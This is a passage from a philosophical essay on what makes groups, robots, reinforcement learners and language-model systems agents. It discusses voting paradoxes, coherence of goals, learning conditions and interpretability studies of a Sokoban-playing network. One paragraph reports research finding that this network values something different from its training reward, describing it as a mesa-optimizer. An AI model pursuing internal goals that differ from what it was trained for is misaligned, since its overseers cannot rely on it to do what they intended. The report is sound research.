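They prove that no rule can do all this. In the case of the three judges, two accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a contract and a breach. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. This implies that there was a contract, which the court has rejected. The theorem extends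 the result to every group of two or more people.

A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. It might rely on its members having similar opinions. If an odd number of members can be lined up so that each claim's supporters are all on one side and its opponents are all on the other, the majority will agree with the middle member about everything. Her judgments are consistent, so the group's are too. But a group cannot count on its members lining up this way. It could instead let one member decide whenever there is a conflict, which would mean ignoring everyone else.

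The group can also leave some questions undecided. Suppose there are k claims at issue, and the group accepts a claim only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it. Fewer than 1/k of the members can then oppose each accepted claim, so at least one member must support all the accepted claims, and they are therefore consistent. With three claims, the rule requires more than two thirds of the votes. A court of three judges would have to be unanimous, so the court in our example would decide nothing.

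Voting on the premises gives up systematicity, because the group treats some claims as prior to others. List and Pettit think this works well when members can agree which claims come first. However, no claim is inherently a premise. The employees might be so sure they cannot afford the guard that they would rather reconsider how dangerous the machine is.

The problem also arises when a group votes on one question at a time. A political party might decide in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it just counts votes each time, it may make promises that it cannot keep together. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that declares purposes will face this dilemma and has to resolve it by requiring the group as a whole to be rational, even when this conflicts with what its members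 think.

List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's attitudes cannot simply track those of its members. The same three judges will convict or acquit depending on the court's procedure, so asking each judge about liability will not reveal the court's view on it. The court's view still follows from the judges' votes on the premises together with the procedure, and List and Pettit agree that a group is nothing more than individuals organised in a certain way.

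### Whether the conditions concern the inside

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit define an agent as a system with states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. One of their examples is a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. Pettit explains that the robot has to adjust its movements to each bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, so it must in some sense register these things. List and Pettit also set standards of rationality, by which an agent's attitudes should fit the facts and one another, and the agent should act as those attitudes require. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs and desires in a similar way to argue that many AI systems are agents.

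List and Pettit identify internal states by the role they play, whatever they are made of, and recommend taking Dennett's intentional stance towards groups, so their definition is less realist than it sounds. If the robot reliably rights bottles of every shape from every direction, something in it must vary with the bottles, and an instrumentalist would call that a representation. A stricter realist would ask whether the robot has a separate state for the bottle's position, which it uses to choose its movements, or only a huge list of responses.

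This is unusually easy to investigate in a committee, because committees write down many of their decisions. Suppose the party's secretary mistakenly records the January decision as a promise to raise taxes. If the party then plans its September budget around the extra money, the minutes are guiding what it does. The error works as a test, like deleting a bridge from a robot's map to see whether its routes change. If the members instead vote from memory and nobody opens the minutes, the party has a record of its decisions but does not use it. So a party can meet even the stricter realist's standard, though not every party will.

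### Whether only the members act

A committee does nothing unless someone signs a letter, makes a speech or pays a bill. Some philosophers therefore say that only the members act, and that talk of what the committee wants is shorthand or metaphor. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, opposes List and Pettit's realism and treats group agency as a fiction.

The court would go on following its precedents after all three judges had retired. Someone who knew all about the three judges might miss this, just as Dennett's Martians miss something when they watch the stockbroker. A pattern that survives a complete change of membership is hard to describe by mentioning only the present members, so the sceptic has to do more than point out that individuals make every movement.

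Strategic voting creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose Judge 1 knows that the court will vote only on the premises, and she cares more about acquitting the defendant than about recording her true opinion of the contract. She votes that there was no contract, although she believes there was. Only Judge 3 now votes that there was a contract, so the court finds the defendant not liable. It would have reached the same verdict by voting directly on liability, so the choice of procedure no longer matters. To explain the verdict, we have to know what Judge 1 wanted.

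Such voting can also give a group a belief that none of its members holds. All three members of a political party might believe that greenhouse gases warm the planet, while two of them oppose any policy to reduce emissions. If the party needs reasons for its policy, those two may vote to deny the warming, and their denial becomes the party's official view. Dennett requires a special explanation for a false belief, and here the explanation is what two members wanted.

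This is a good objection to the idea that a procedure puts the group, rather than its members, in control of its opinions, but a weaker one to the idea that the group is an agent. Once the party has officially denied the warming, we can predict that it will vote against a carbon tax and criticise a climate treaty, whatever led its members to adopt that view. We still call individual people agents when they believe convenient falsehoods.

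The sceptic's case is strongest when members disregard the official view as soon as it becomes inconvenient. If the party denies the warming on Monday to oppose a tax and affirms it on Tuesday to win a subsidy for sea walls, its stated beliefs won't help predict what it does on Wednesday, and the members' private aims will predict it much better. A committee that always does what one scheming member wants resembles the body controlled from Mars, because that member's goals explain everything it does. Whether a group is an agent therefore depends partly on how far its past decisions bind its members, and the answer may differ between a supreme court and a dinner club.

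### Goals that undo each other's work

Each of the court's judgments had majority support on its own, and the trouble appeared only when they were combined. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) finds a similar gap in realist theories of agency. He mainly asks what would make an AI system an agent, but his argument applies to any system with several goals.

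If a system keeps working against itself, its behaviour may have no pattern that would lead an instrumentalist to ascribe goals to it. The behavioural test therefore already requires some coherence. But realists, as Sprevak and Fallon explain in *Intro to the Symposium*, usually treat whether a system has one representation as largely independent of whether it has another. A system could then have any number of goals that do not fit together. Shea argues that realists should therefore add coherence as a further requirement on agents.

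Imagine a household robot with two goals stored in separate parts of its memory. One is to have the books on the shelf, and the other is to have them beside the armchair. Every few minutes a random signal selects one of the goals, and the robot works out an efficient route and moves the books to the matching place. It responds to changes in the value of an outcome, because it would immediately stop taking books to the armchair if its owner gave up reading. By evening it has moved the books a hundred times, and they may be back where they started.

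A realist who opens the robot will find two goal representations, each guiding its movements as goal-directed action requires. Someone who watches it only from outside and thinks it is trying to tidy the books away will be wrong whenever the other goal is guiding it, and if she ascribes both goals, she will not know what it will do next.

She might suggest that the robot has a single goal, to keep the books moving. As McGregor and colleagues showed, we can always find some goal that fits what a system does. This goal fits the day's record well but gets the robot's dispositions wrong. If someone blocked the way to the armchair, a robot with that goal could carry the books round the kitchen, but this robot would look for another route to the armchair.

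Shea requires a coherence that goes beyond logical consistency. In his example, a man at a buffet wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him, which are not contradictory goals. But if he refuses cake to impress his friends and a minute later piles his plate with it, he loses much of what he gained by refusing. He has to weigh the two goals against each other in a reasonably stable way so that one action doesn't spoil the result of another. The judges' difficulty was different because it concerned what a group can believe at one time.

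A system with only one goal, such as a thermostat, hardly needs mechanisms of coherence, because it has no other goal to sacrifice that one for. A creature with many goals and many ways of pursuing them has far more opportunities to defeat its own efforts, so Shea thinks the need for these mechanisms grows as the means of choosing and controlling behaviour become more complex. Some of those means themselves promote coherence. For example, a robot that plans far enough ahead and takes both goals into account might detect that it is about to undo its last hour's work.

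A premise-based voting rule is one mechanism of coherence, and the internal signal that makes *E. coli* tumble is a much simpler one. In a person, a stable ranking of goals might be another. Shea notes that biologists also assume some unity of purpose when they treat an organism as a rational agent to make sense of its evolved features.

### One incoherent agent or two coherent ones

A realist could draw two conclusions from Shea's argument. Sprevak and Fallon suggest that realists might learn to ascribe representations to agents in whole groups rather than one by one. This could mean that the robot does not really represent either goal, because the two do not fit together. Shea concludes more moderately that the robot may represent both goals and still lack something that agents have. His version seems better, because we can explain each trip by the goal that guided it, and we would lose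 this explanation if we denied that the robot represented the goals.

The robot might also be described as two agents that take turns controlling one set of wheels. Suppose one housemate keeps shelving the books while the other keeps bringing them back to the armchair. Their flat never gets any tidier, but both housemates are agents. On this view, coherence would be what makes several goals belong to a single agent, and a lack of it would not show that there was no agency.

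Shea could accept this, since he asks whether the system as a whole is an agent. Similarly, when a committee's members agree on nothing, we doubt that the committee is an agent, not that its members are. But accepting this point limits what the argument can show. Each half of the robot would have to be assessed separately, and a half with only one goal would pass any test of coherence without a special mechanism.

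To find out whether a system meets Shea's condition, we could make its goals conflict and see how it trades them off. We might offer an animal food in a place where it also risks attack, vary the amount of food and the danger, and repeat the choices in a different order. If it accepts a risk for ten pellets, it should not keep refusing the same risk for twenty when nothing else has changed. This would show how coherent its choices are, but to find out what makes them coherent, we would have to interfere with the parts that seem to weigh food against danger and see whether its choices become erratic.

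For an instrumentalist, the argument adds nothing to the behavioural test, which already favours systems that behave coherently. For a realist, it means that the system's internal organisation must be coherent, and coherent behaviour is evidence of this, though not conclusive evidence. Block's programmers could store a sensible trade-off for every situation, and their machine would then behave coherently without ever weighing one goal against another.

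### People who work against themselves

Human beings may not be coherent enough to pass this test. People set an alarm for six and then turn it off at six, for example. If agency required perfect unity of purpose, no human would be an agent, and Shea himself says that substantial incoherence is normal in human action.

He answers that agency has several dimensions, each a matter of degree. One is how elaborately a system represents its goals and works out how to achieve them, and another is how well it keeps those goals from interfering with each other. A person who sometimes defeats her own plans can still limit the damage in many ways, such as making lists, keeping promises, and putting the alarm clock across the room. The behavioural test does not require perfection either, since Dennett allowed that a pattern can be real despite some noise.

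In *Segmented Agency*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram (2013) questions whether unity is even a good ideal. He attacks the common view that a healthy agent has integrated its goals and values into one consistent pattern, and his main target is Bratman's theory of self-governing policies. Millgram doubts that most people have a consistent set of such policies. Children pick up policies from their parents, friends and television, and there is no reason to expect them to agree.

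Millgram's own view starts from the human ability to adapt to several ways of life in turn, whereas other species adapt to a particular one over many generations. Someone may be a philosopher, then a journalist for a political party, then a media consultant. Each role has its own standards and idea of what is worth doing. Millgram compares a person's policies within one role to a spine, and argues that no further policies normally join one spine to the next. Routine changes can be exceptions. An employee may have one policy for the office and another for home, and switch between them on the way.

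To show why people need to be able to abandon their policies, Millgram imagines a Jewish professor of philosophy in Germany in the 1930s. His policies are to follow the advice of his old doctoral supervisor, to ignore outlandish rumours when making important decisions, and to keep politics out of his career. These were sensible enough before the Nazis came to power. Now his supervisor tells him that things will improve, the rumours are about what happens to people who have been arrested, and he has lost his job because of politics. His policies give him no reason to reconsider them. If he drops them all and leaves the country, no policy is guiding him, yet he is surely thinking for himself.

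Millgram argues that a better policy, such as reconsidering everything in an emergency, would not solve his problem, because people cannot plan for what they cannot foresee and no policy could specify how to recognise every emergency. People in specialised roles also develop concepts that outsiders do not understand. A policy that covered every situation would have to use all of those concepts, so nobody could understand it well enough to adopt it.

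This need not conflict with Shea's view. Millgram distinguishes a segmented agent from a fragmented one, whose goals conflict all the time. The philosopher or journalist can be quite coherent within each segment. Shea objects to actions that undermine what the system was trying to achieve shortly before, and a person who changes career after ten years does not necessarily do that. Unlike the robot, which will soon be carrying the same books back again, the professor has given up his old goals for good.

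Millgram's example counts against the idea that more coherence always means more agency. A mechanism that kept the professor's goals in perfect order would have kept him in Germany. Shea can reply that a sophisticated mechanism need not be rigid and should sometimes allow an agent to start again. But he would then need to explain how starting again differs from merely losing coherence, and Millgram argues that no policy the person already has can always distinguish the two.

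The appeal to degrees also doesn't settle how much balance between goals agency requires at minimum. We may agree that a person who balances her goals well has more agency than one who constantly defeats her own plans, without agreeing that a system with no such balance has no agency. The book-carrying robot is the best candidate for a system that lacks agency for this reason alone, but it is hard to rule out that the robot contains two simple agents.

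## The reward-trained program: must an agent learn and plan?

Someone wrote the book-carrying robot's two goals into its memory. Many other programs start by acting at random and improve through reinforcement learning. At each step, the program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and produces an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and a new state, which depends partly on the action. Training adjusts the program to earn as much reward as possible over all the steps, not just the next one. In 2015, for example, a program called DQN learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do, from the screen pixels and the score.

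Computer scientists call reward-trained programs agents, though hardly anyone would call a spam filter one. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this distinction is justified. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that only a system that has learned can be an agent.

### Learning what to do with a signal

Dretske developed this view in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He held that action is behaviour governed by thought. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output is an action only if an internal state causes it and three conditions hold:

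1. states of that type are correlated with some feature of the surroundings;
2. the system has learned to produce that type of output when it is in such a state; and
3. it learned this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a young bird pecks at all sorts of things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view. The good taste strengthens the connection between that state and pecking. If the state had been correlated with gravel, pecking would have brought no reward and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird pecks because it thinks there is one in front of it.

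The third condition is meant to ensure that what the state is about affects behaviour. The nervous climber's thought loosened his grip only by frightening him, whereas the bird's state leads to pecking because it correlates with red pellets.

A thermostat also has an internal state that is correlated with cold and turns on the heater, but a designer connected that state to the heater. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some state that is correlated with the season, but evolution connected that state to the colour change. Neither is an agent on Dretske's account.

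The same goes for a mechanical bird whose builder has wired it to peck at red pellets. We could give it the real bird's ability to learn, so that it would stop pecking if the pellets became nasty. The two birds would then have the same dispositions, but the mechanical bird's first pecks would not be actions, because it had not learned to make them.

Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that a system is more autonomous if it depends less on information that its designers put into it. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues similarly that agents must control what they do, and that a system gains control by learning which behaviour succeeds. In one of Räz's examples, a simulated defender has to block an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the defender has to learn which way to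 go for each arrow. A weaker answer to Dennett is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, which assumes that we already know they are not.

Räz accepts that humans are not agents at birth. This is a serious drawback of requiring learning, and other animals make it worse. A spider that builds its first web without having seen one is surely acting. Learning is one way for behaviour to become a system's own, but Barandiaran and colleagues found another in the bacterium, whose swimming helps keep it alive whether or not it has learned anything.

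### A copy with no past

Philosophers test such theories by imagining that chance assembles a perfect replica of an adult human in a swamp. The replica would greet the original's friends and drive home, but it would have learned nothing. Butlin accepts that it would not be an agent at first. On this view, two birds with identical brains could peck at identical pellets, and only one would be acting. Block, by contrast, thought that a machine's history did not affect whether it was intelligent.

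Butlin defends the role of history by comparing goals with biological functions. On a widely held view, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts were selected for doing so. A heart that came together by chance would have no function, so it could not malfunction. Butlin argues that learning can likewise set a standard by which a whole system succeeds or fails. But if the replica reached for a door handle and missed, it would seem to have failed at something, even though it had never learned to open doors.

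The replica would soon start to learn, and since Butlin thinks reinforcement learners become agents gradually, it could gradually become one too. But then a copied bird's first peck would not be an action, while its thousandth might be, even if it pecked in exactly the same way each time.

Engineers routinely train a program on one computer and copy it to others. The copies have never had any training, but the original's training explains what they do, so they probably meet the condition. Butlin also says that a program still acts after engineers have switched off its learning, because its past learning still explains its outputs. Only a file of random digits that happened to match the trained program would be like the replica in the swamp. We would need to know where a system came from to apply a condition of this kind.

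### Pandas and video games

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions count too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning. For each picture, it gave every category a probability, and the training procedure then adjusted the network to make the correct label more likely next time. AlexNet ended up with patterns of internal activity that were correlated with pictures of pandas and caused it to answer "panda", and training preserved this connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. But although it has a function, as a heart does, it does not seem to pursue a goal.

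Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in two ways. The reward does not tell the program which action would have been correct, and the program's actions affect which states it meets next. AlexNet's output for one picture has no effect on which picture it gets next. A game-playing program, however, has to learn to make moves that earn nothing now but lead to situations where it can score later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and makes it a condition for agency. On this account, an agent must have learned to produce some of its outputs through a process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and that tends to increase reward over a series of steps.

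This requirement excludes a robot with a fixed program for getting through one particular maze, because it has learned nothing. It also excludes a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices never change the situation it faces. A person who spends an evening choosing between slot machines is still acting, but Butlin can reply that the person became an agent by learning other things.

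A harder case is a program that imitates an agent. Engineers could record what a trained game-player does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second program to do the same. Butlin says that only the first program is an agent, because the imitator's training never used information about the results of its own moves. But the original's learning explains the imitator's moves too, just as it explains those of a copied file. If the copied file is an agent and the imitator is not, the reason may be that copying a file preserves the original's internal organisation and imitation might not. Whether a program is an agent would then depend on how it is organised rather than on its history.

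Imitation may also pass on some of that organisation. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained on unlabelled records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. A simple classifier could identify the current subgoal from the network's internal activity, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network's layers. But the network could have tracked these subgoals without having them itself, just as a football commentator predicting a pass keeps track of what the players are trying to do.

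### One maze, two programs

Reinforcement learners can take later rewards into account in two ways. A model-free program stores a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. A model-based program stores what each action leads to and uses this to work out the best action when it has to choose.

Imagine a maze that starts in a hall. The left door leads to a blue room and the right door to a green room, and going through either door gives no reward. Each room has two exits, which end the game and give a reward.

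| Exit | Reward |
|---|---|
| Blue room, left | 10 |
| Blue room, right | 2 |
| Green room, left | 6 |
| Green room, right | 4 |

We can train the first program by Q-learning, the model-free method that DQN uses. It stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, starting at 0. After each action, it calculates an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value in the new state, or 0 if the game is over. The discount factor γ, which we set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The program then changes Q(s, a) by half the error.

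Suppose the program first goes through the left door and then the left exit. The door's value stays at 0, because every action in the blue room still has a value of 0. The error for the exit is 10, so its value rises to 5. On the second trip, the error for the door is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the door's value rises to 2.25, and the reward has begun to affect the choice that led to it. After enough trips through the whole maze, the exits' values match their rewards, the left door's value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the right door's is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The program then goes left twice and earns 10.

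The second program works like R-Max, a model-based method. It has a table of where each action leads and a table of the rewards. In the hall, it calculates that the left door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right door 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. It also goes left twice.

Suppose the blue room's left exit stops giving a reward, and we want to update the programs before their next trip. In the model-based program, we change one reward from 10 to 0. The program then calculates that the left door is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it goes right and gets 6. The model-free program has no separate record of the reward. If we leave its values alone, it goes left twice and gets nothing. If we change the exit's value to 0, it still goes through the left door, because 9 is more than 5.4.

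| Program | Door | Exit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, one reward changed | Right | Left | 6 |
| Model-free, nothing changed | Left | Left | 0 |
| Model-free, exit's value changed | Left | Right | 2 |

If the model-free program has to find out for itself and always takes the action with the highest value, it makes three worthless trips. The left door's value stays at 9 after the first trip, then falls to 6.75 after the second and 4.5 after the third, and on the fourth trip the program goes right. The model-based program would need only one bad trip to correct its table. The model-free program is like the overtrained rat, which kept pressing the lever for pellets it would not eat.

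Butlin counts both programs as agents, because both learned to value the left door for what it led to. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter and requires an agent to be able to model what its actions would lead to, which the model-free program does not do.

If we typed both tables into the model-based program ourselves, it would choose just as well, but Butlin would no longer call it an agent, because it would have learned nothing. The model-free program would still count as an agent, although it copes far worse with change. These verdicts seem the wrong way round. Butlin can reply that the model-based program would be relying on our knowledge of the maze, but people often rely on maps made by others. They did have to learn to read maps, so the example does not refute the learning condition, but it suggests that learning matters less than what the system can do with the information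 it has.

### Acting for a reason

In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) claims that programs which use a model to search ahead have a form of agency that we can reasonably call acting for reasons. The model-based program moves right because the green room has an exit with a reward of 6. The program represents this fact, and the fact counts in favour of moving right. Its reward table plays something like the role of a desire in Davidson's theory, and its table of where actions lead is something like a belief.

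Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that this is only goal-directed control. Dung points out that motor representations in the brain can also drive behaviour by calculating possible outcomes, although the person can neither reflect on nor experience them. When a woman picks up a cup, such calculations help guide her arm, but they are not her reasons for picking it up. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can also think about its reasons as reasons, and approve or reject them. To count as beliefs, its states must have some internal structure, respond to new evidence, and combine flexibly with other information and different motives. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without meeting all these conditions.

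The comparison with motor control is a weaker objection than it seems. The woman has other beliefs and desires, such as wanting some coffee, that explain why she picked up the cup. The maze program has only its search, which determines everything it does, so it has no reasons unless the search provides them.

Requiring the ability to reflect also seems too demanding, since dogs and infants seem to act for reasons without it. Butlin acknowledges that philosophers often mean something more demanding by intentional action, so the dispute is partly about what to call the simpler kind. Dung's account of belief is more useful here because we can test the program against it. The program's information that the left door leads to the blue room combines easily with different motives, because the program can use it whatever reward each exit gives. But the information has almost no internal structure,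 since "blue room" is only a label in a table.

### Plans in a network trained without a model

The term "model-free" describes how a program was trained, not what it contains afterwards. Researchers have studied what such programs contain by using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

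Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned to play a game on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by them when acting. The network's designers had given it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching ahead.

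They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether it would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the player would move. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the picture of the board, which suggests that they were reading information the network had computed rather than solving the puzzle themselves.

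The predicted pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the plans became more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the time these plans appeared.

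To check whether the network used the plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player had a short and a long route, and another 200 in which one of the boxes did. The network normally took the short route. They then altered its activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. They counted an alteration as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made random alterations of similar size.

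| Layer altered | Player's route: planned change | Player's route: random change | Box's route: planned change | Box's route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network used what the probes found, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues could not establish. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from individual examples in which the network replaced a bad plan with a better one.

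Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network and were more cautious about whether it evaluates plans. Their probe predicted the boxes' movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so, as if it were using the extra time to plan. But they found no record in the network of how good each competing plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not produce several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

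### How the plans grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found where the network stores its plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent future movements. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not due only to the number of channels erased.

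The connections between channels extend each path by a square or so at a time, from both ends. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network therefore chooses between alternatives, but these seem to be pieces of a path rather than complete plans. This would help explain why the earlier study found no values for whole plans.

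The researchers used their understanding of this process to make the network solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Longer paths tended to fade before they were complete, so the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

They also found a small difference between the training reward and what the network values. During training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points, so longer paths earned less. But the numbers in the path channels do not depend on a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path joins up sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer one. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that uses its own internal reasoning to pursue goals, which may differ from what it was trained for.

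The network contains part of a model of the game, although nobody trained it with one. It can revise its plans when walls appear or disappear in the middle of a level, which a simple table of stored values could not do. But if the game began to deduct points for boxes on targets, the network would presumably go on pushing them there, because its only input is the board and it has no place to record that targets are now bad. So it can plan a new route to a goal but would fail a test of outcome devaluation, which requires the separate ability to adjust when the goal's value changes.

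### Looking for goals without knowing what they are

The Sokoban researchers knew what the network was trying to do. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that would work when nobody knows the goal. They start from a program's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. They compare how likely that policy would be if someone had invented a random reward and found a nearly optimal policy for it, and how likely it would be if someone had simply picked a policy at random:

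G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

In practice, they make equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from a reward, G is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. Another version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero nearly everywhere. These are simpler, so they are less likely to fit a policy only because someone designed them to fit it.

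The measure cannot detect any goals in our maze. The maze has two choices in each of three places, so there are eight policies. If the rewards are random, each policy is equally likely to be the best, so each has a probability of 1/8 under both methods and a score of 1. The measure works only in environments where some behaviour is pointless whatever the reward. In Xu and Rivera's small random environments, a program could always stay where it was, and staying put was the best clue that a policy was random.

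Their results in larger environments were mixed. In a game about driving a taxi, they changed 70 or 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They also trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others feedback on only a few. A classifier could identify how sparse the feedback had been from the models' internal activity, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems.

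The language-model experiment shows that sparse feedback leaves a recognisable trace. It does not show that this trace has anything to do with goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard question that inference. Under both kinds of feedback, the models learned to produce given tokens, which is supervised learning, so neither kind would have made them agents by Butlin's standard.

### When a state represents something to be done

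Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, offers a way to decide what such findings show. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but Ward sees no reason to say the firing represents an order to contract. It is only a trigger, because it always produces the same behaviour. By contrast, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex that leads the monkey to grasp an object can produce different movements of the fingers and arm, depending on the object and where the hand starts.

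On Ward's account, a state that shapes behaviour represents an outcome if and only if it meets two conditions. It must make a specific contribution to the outcome, so that fine changes in the state bring about fine changes in the outcome. It must also be able to bring about the outcome through different behaviours, even if it never has to. Ward requires this because representations should help explain how a system reaches the same outcome when conditions vary. If a state always produces the same behaviour, an ordinary causal explanation is enough.

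In the maze, the model-free program's stored value of 9 is a trigger, because it can only make the program go through the left door, wherever that door leads. But if we swapped the two rooms and updated the model-based program's table of where the doors lead, its reward entry of 10, unchanged, would make it go right and then left. That entry therefore represents reaching the exit as something to be done.

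The main difficulty is how to count behaviours. If a heartbeat at 80 beats a minute is a different behaviour from one at 90, the heart may seem to represent the circulation of the blood. Ward suggests that we could count behaviours according to the purpose of the explanation, or count two as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently, but acknowledges problems with both answers. A thermostat's dial is a harder case than the heart. A setting of 20 degrees turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, and turning the dial slightly changes the temperature slightly. The setting seems to represent 20 degrees, unless switching on and switching off count as one behaviour.

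The Sokoban network's path channels do well by Ward's standard. To push a box to the right, the player must get to the box's left side, and the moves this takes depend on where the player is standing. So a high number in a "right" channel can lead to different moves that end in the same push. When Taufeeque and colleagues altered the channels for box movements, the player's next move changed as intended in 86% of cases.

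These channels represent steps in a plan, not the goal of getting boxes onto targets. The network also has channels that mark the targets, and because paths grow backwards from these marks, the same mark can lead to different pushes in different levels. But the direct evidence that the network represents the goal is weaker. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change which target the network would fill next. Even by their most generous measure, its actions changed as intended in only 13% of cases, compared with 82% when they tried to change the direction of a box. Their probe may have picked up activity that was only correlated with the choice of target. A better test would be to make the network register a target on an empty square and see whether it pushes a box there by whatever route the walls allow.

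## The language model: how the conditions apply to a system that talks and acts

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any piece of text, how likely each token is to come next. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict a huge amount of human writing, then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out tasks. If another program treats some of the output as commands, such as an instruction to open a file, the model can operate a computer.

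By late 2026, language models with such tools often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Suppose a shopkeeper asks one to find out why her website rejects orders on 29 February. It reads the code, reproduces the error, rewrites a function and runs the tests. If a test fails, it tries another repair, and if a file is missing, it looks for a copy. We can predict much of this by ascribing to it the goal of fixing the website and beliefs about what the files contain. Nobody could predict these repairs by following the calculations through the network, whereas the design stance predicted the thermostat's behaviour as easily as ascribing goals and beliefs did.

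The system also cannot just be looking up its replies, as Block's machine does, because Shieber's calculation shows that no store in our universe could hold enough replies for a job this long. The behavioural case for agency is therefore strong, and the remaining question is how well language models meet the added conditions.

### The network, the character and the whole system

Before we apply the conditions to a chatbot, we have to decide what counts as "the system". In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) find this hard to say. The system could be the text the network is processing, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware underneath, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

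The trained network is a very large file of numbers, which usually stays the same while people use it. At any moment it may be helping one person argue for a tax and another argue against it. If we ascribed both goals to the network, it would be even less coherent than the robot that kept moving the same books back and forth. We could instead say that it has one goal, to help whoever is using it, but we could predict very little from this until we knew what each user had asked for.

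A second candidate is the character the network presents. Developers train the network to write as a helpful assistant with a consistent manner, though a user can often ask it to write as a pirate instead. We ascribe goals to this character, but we also ascribe goals to Sherlock Holmes, and we don't think he is an agent. Unlike Holmes's decisions, though, the assistant's decisions can have real effects, such as deleting a file.

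The third candidate is the whole system, which includes the network, its instructions, its notes and its tools. It can keep track of a job over several days, which the network cannot do without a record. If engineers replaced the network overnight with a newer one, the system might read its notes and carry on, as a court keeps following its precedents under new judges. The whole system is usually the best candidate because it has both lasting states and effects on the world. Several of the arguments for and against agency in language models are about different candidates.

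### Beliefs written in English

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that whole systems of this kind can have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a short English description of its job, relationships and goals. A program records the inhabitant's observations as a list of sentences, then uses a language model to pick out the relevant memories, draw general conclusions from them and plan the day. One inhabitant, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans.

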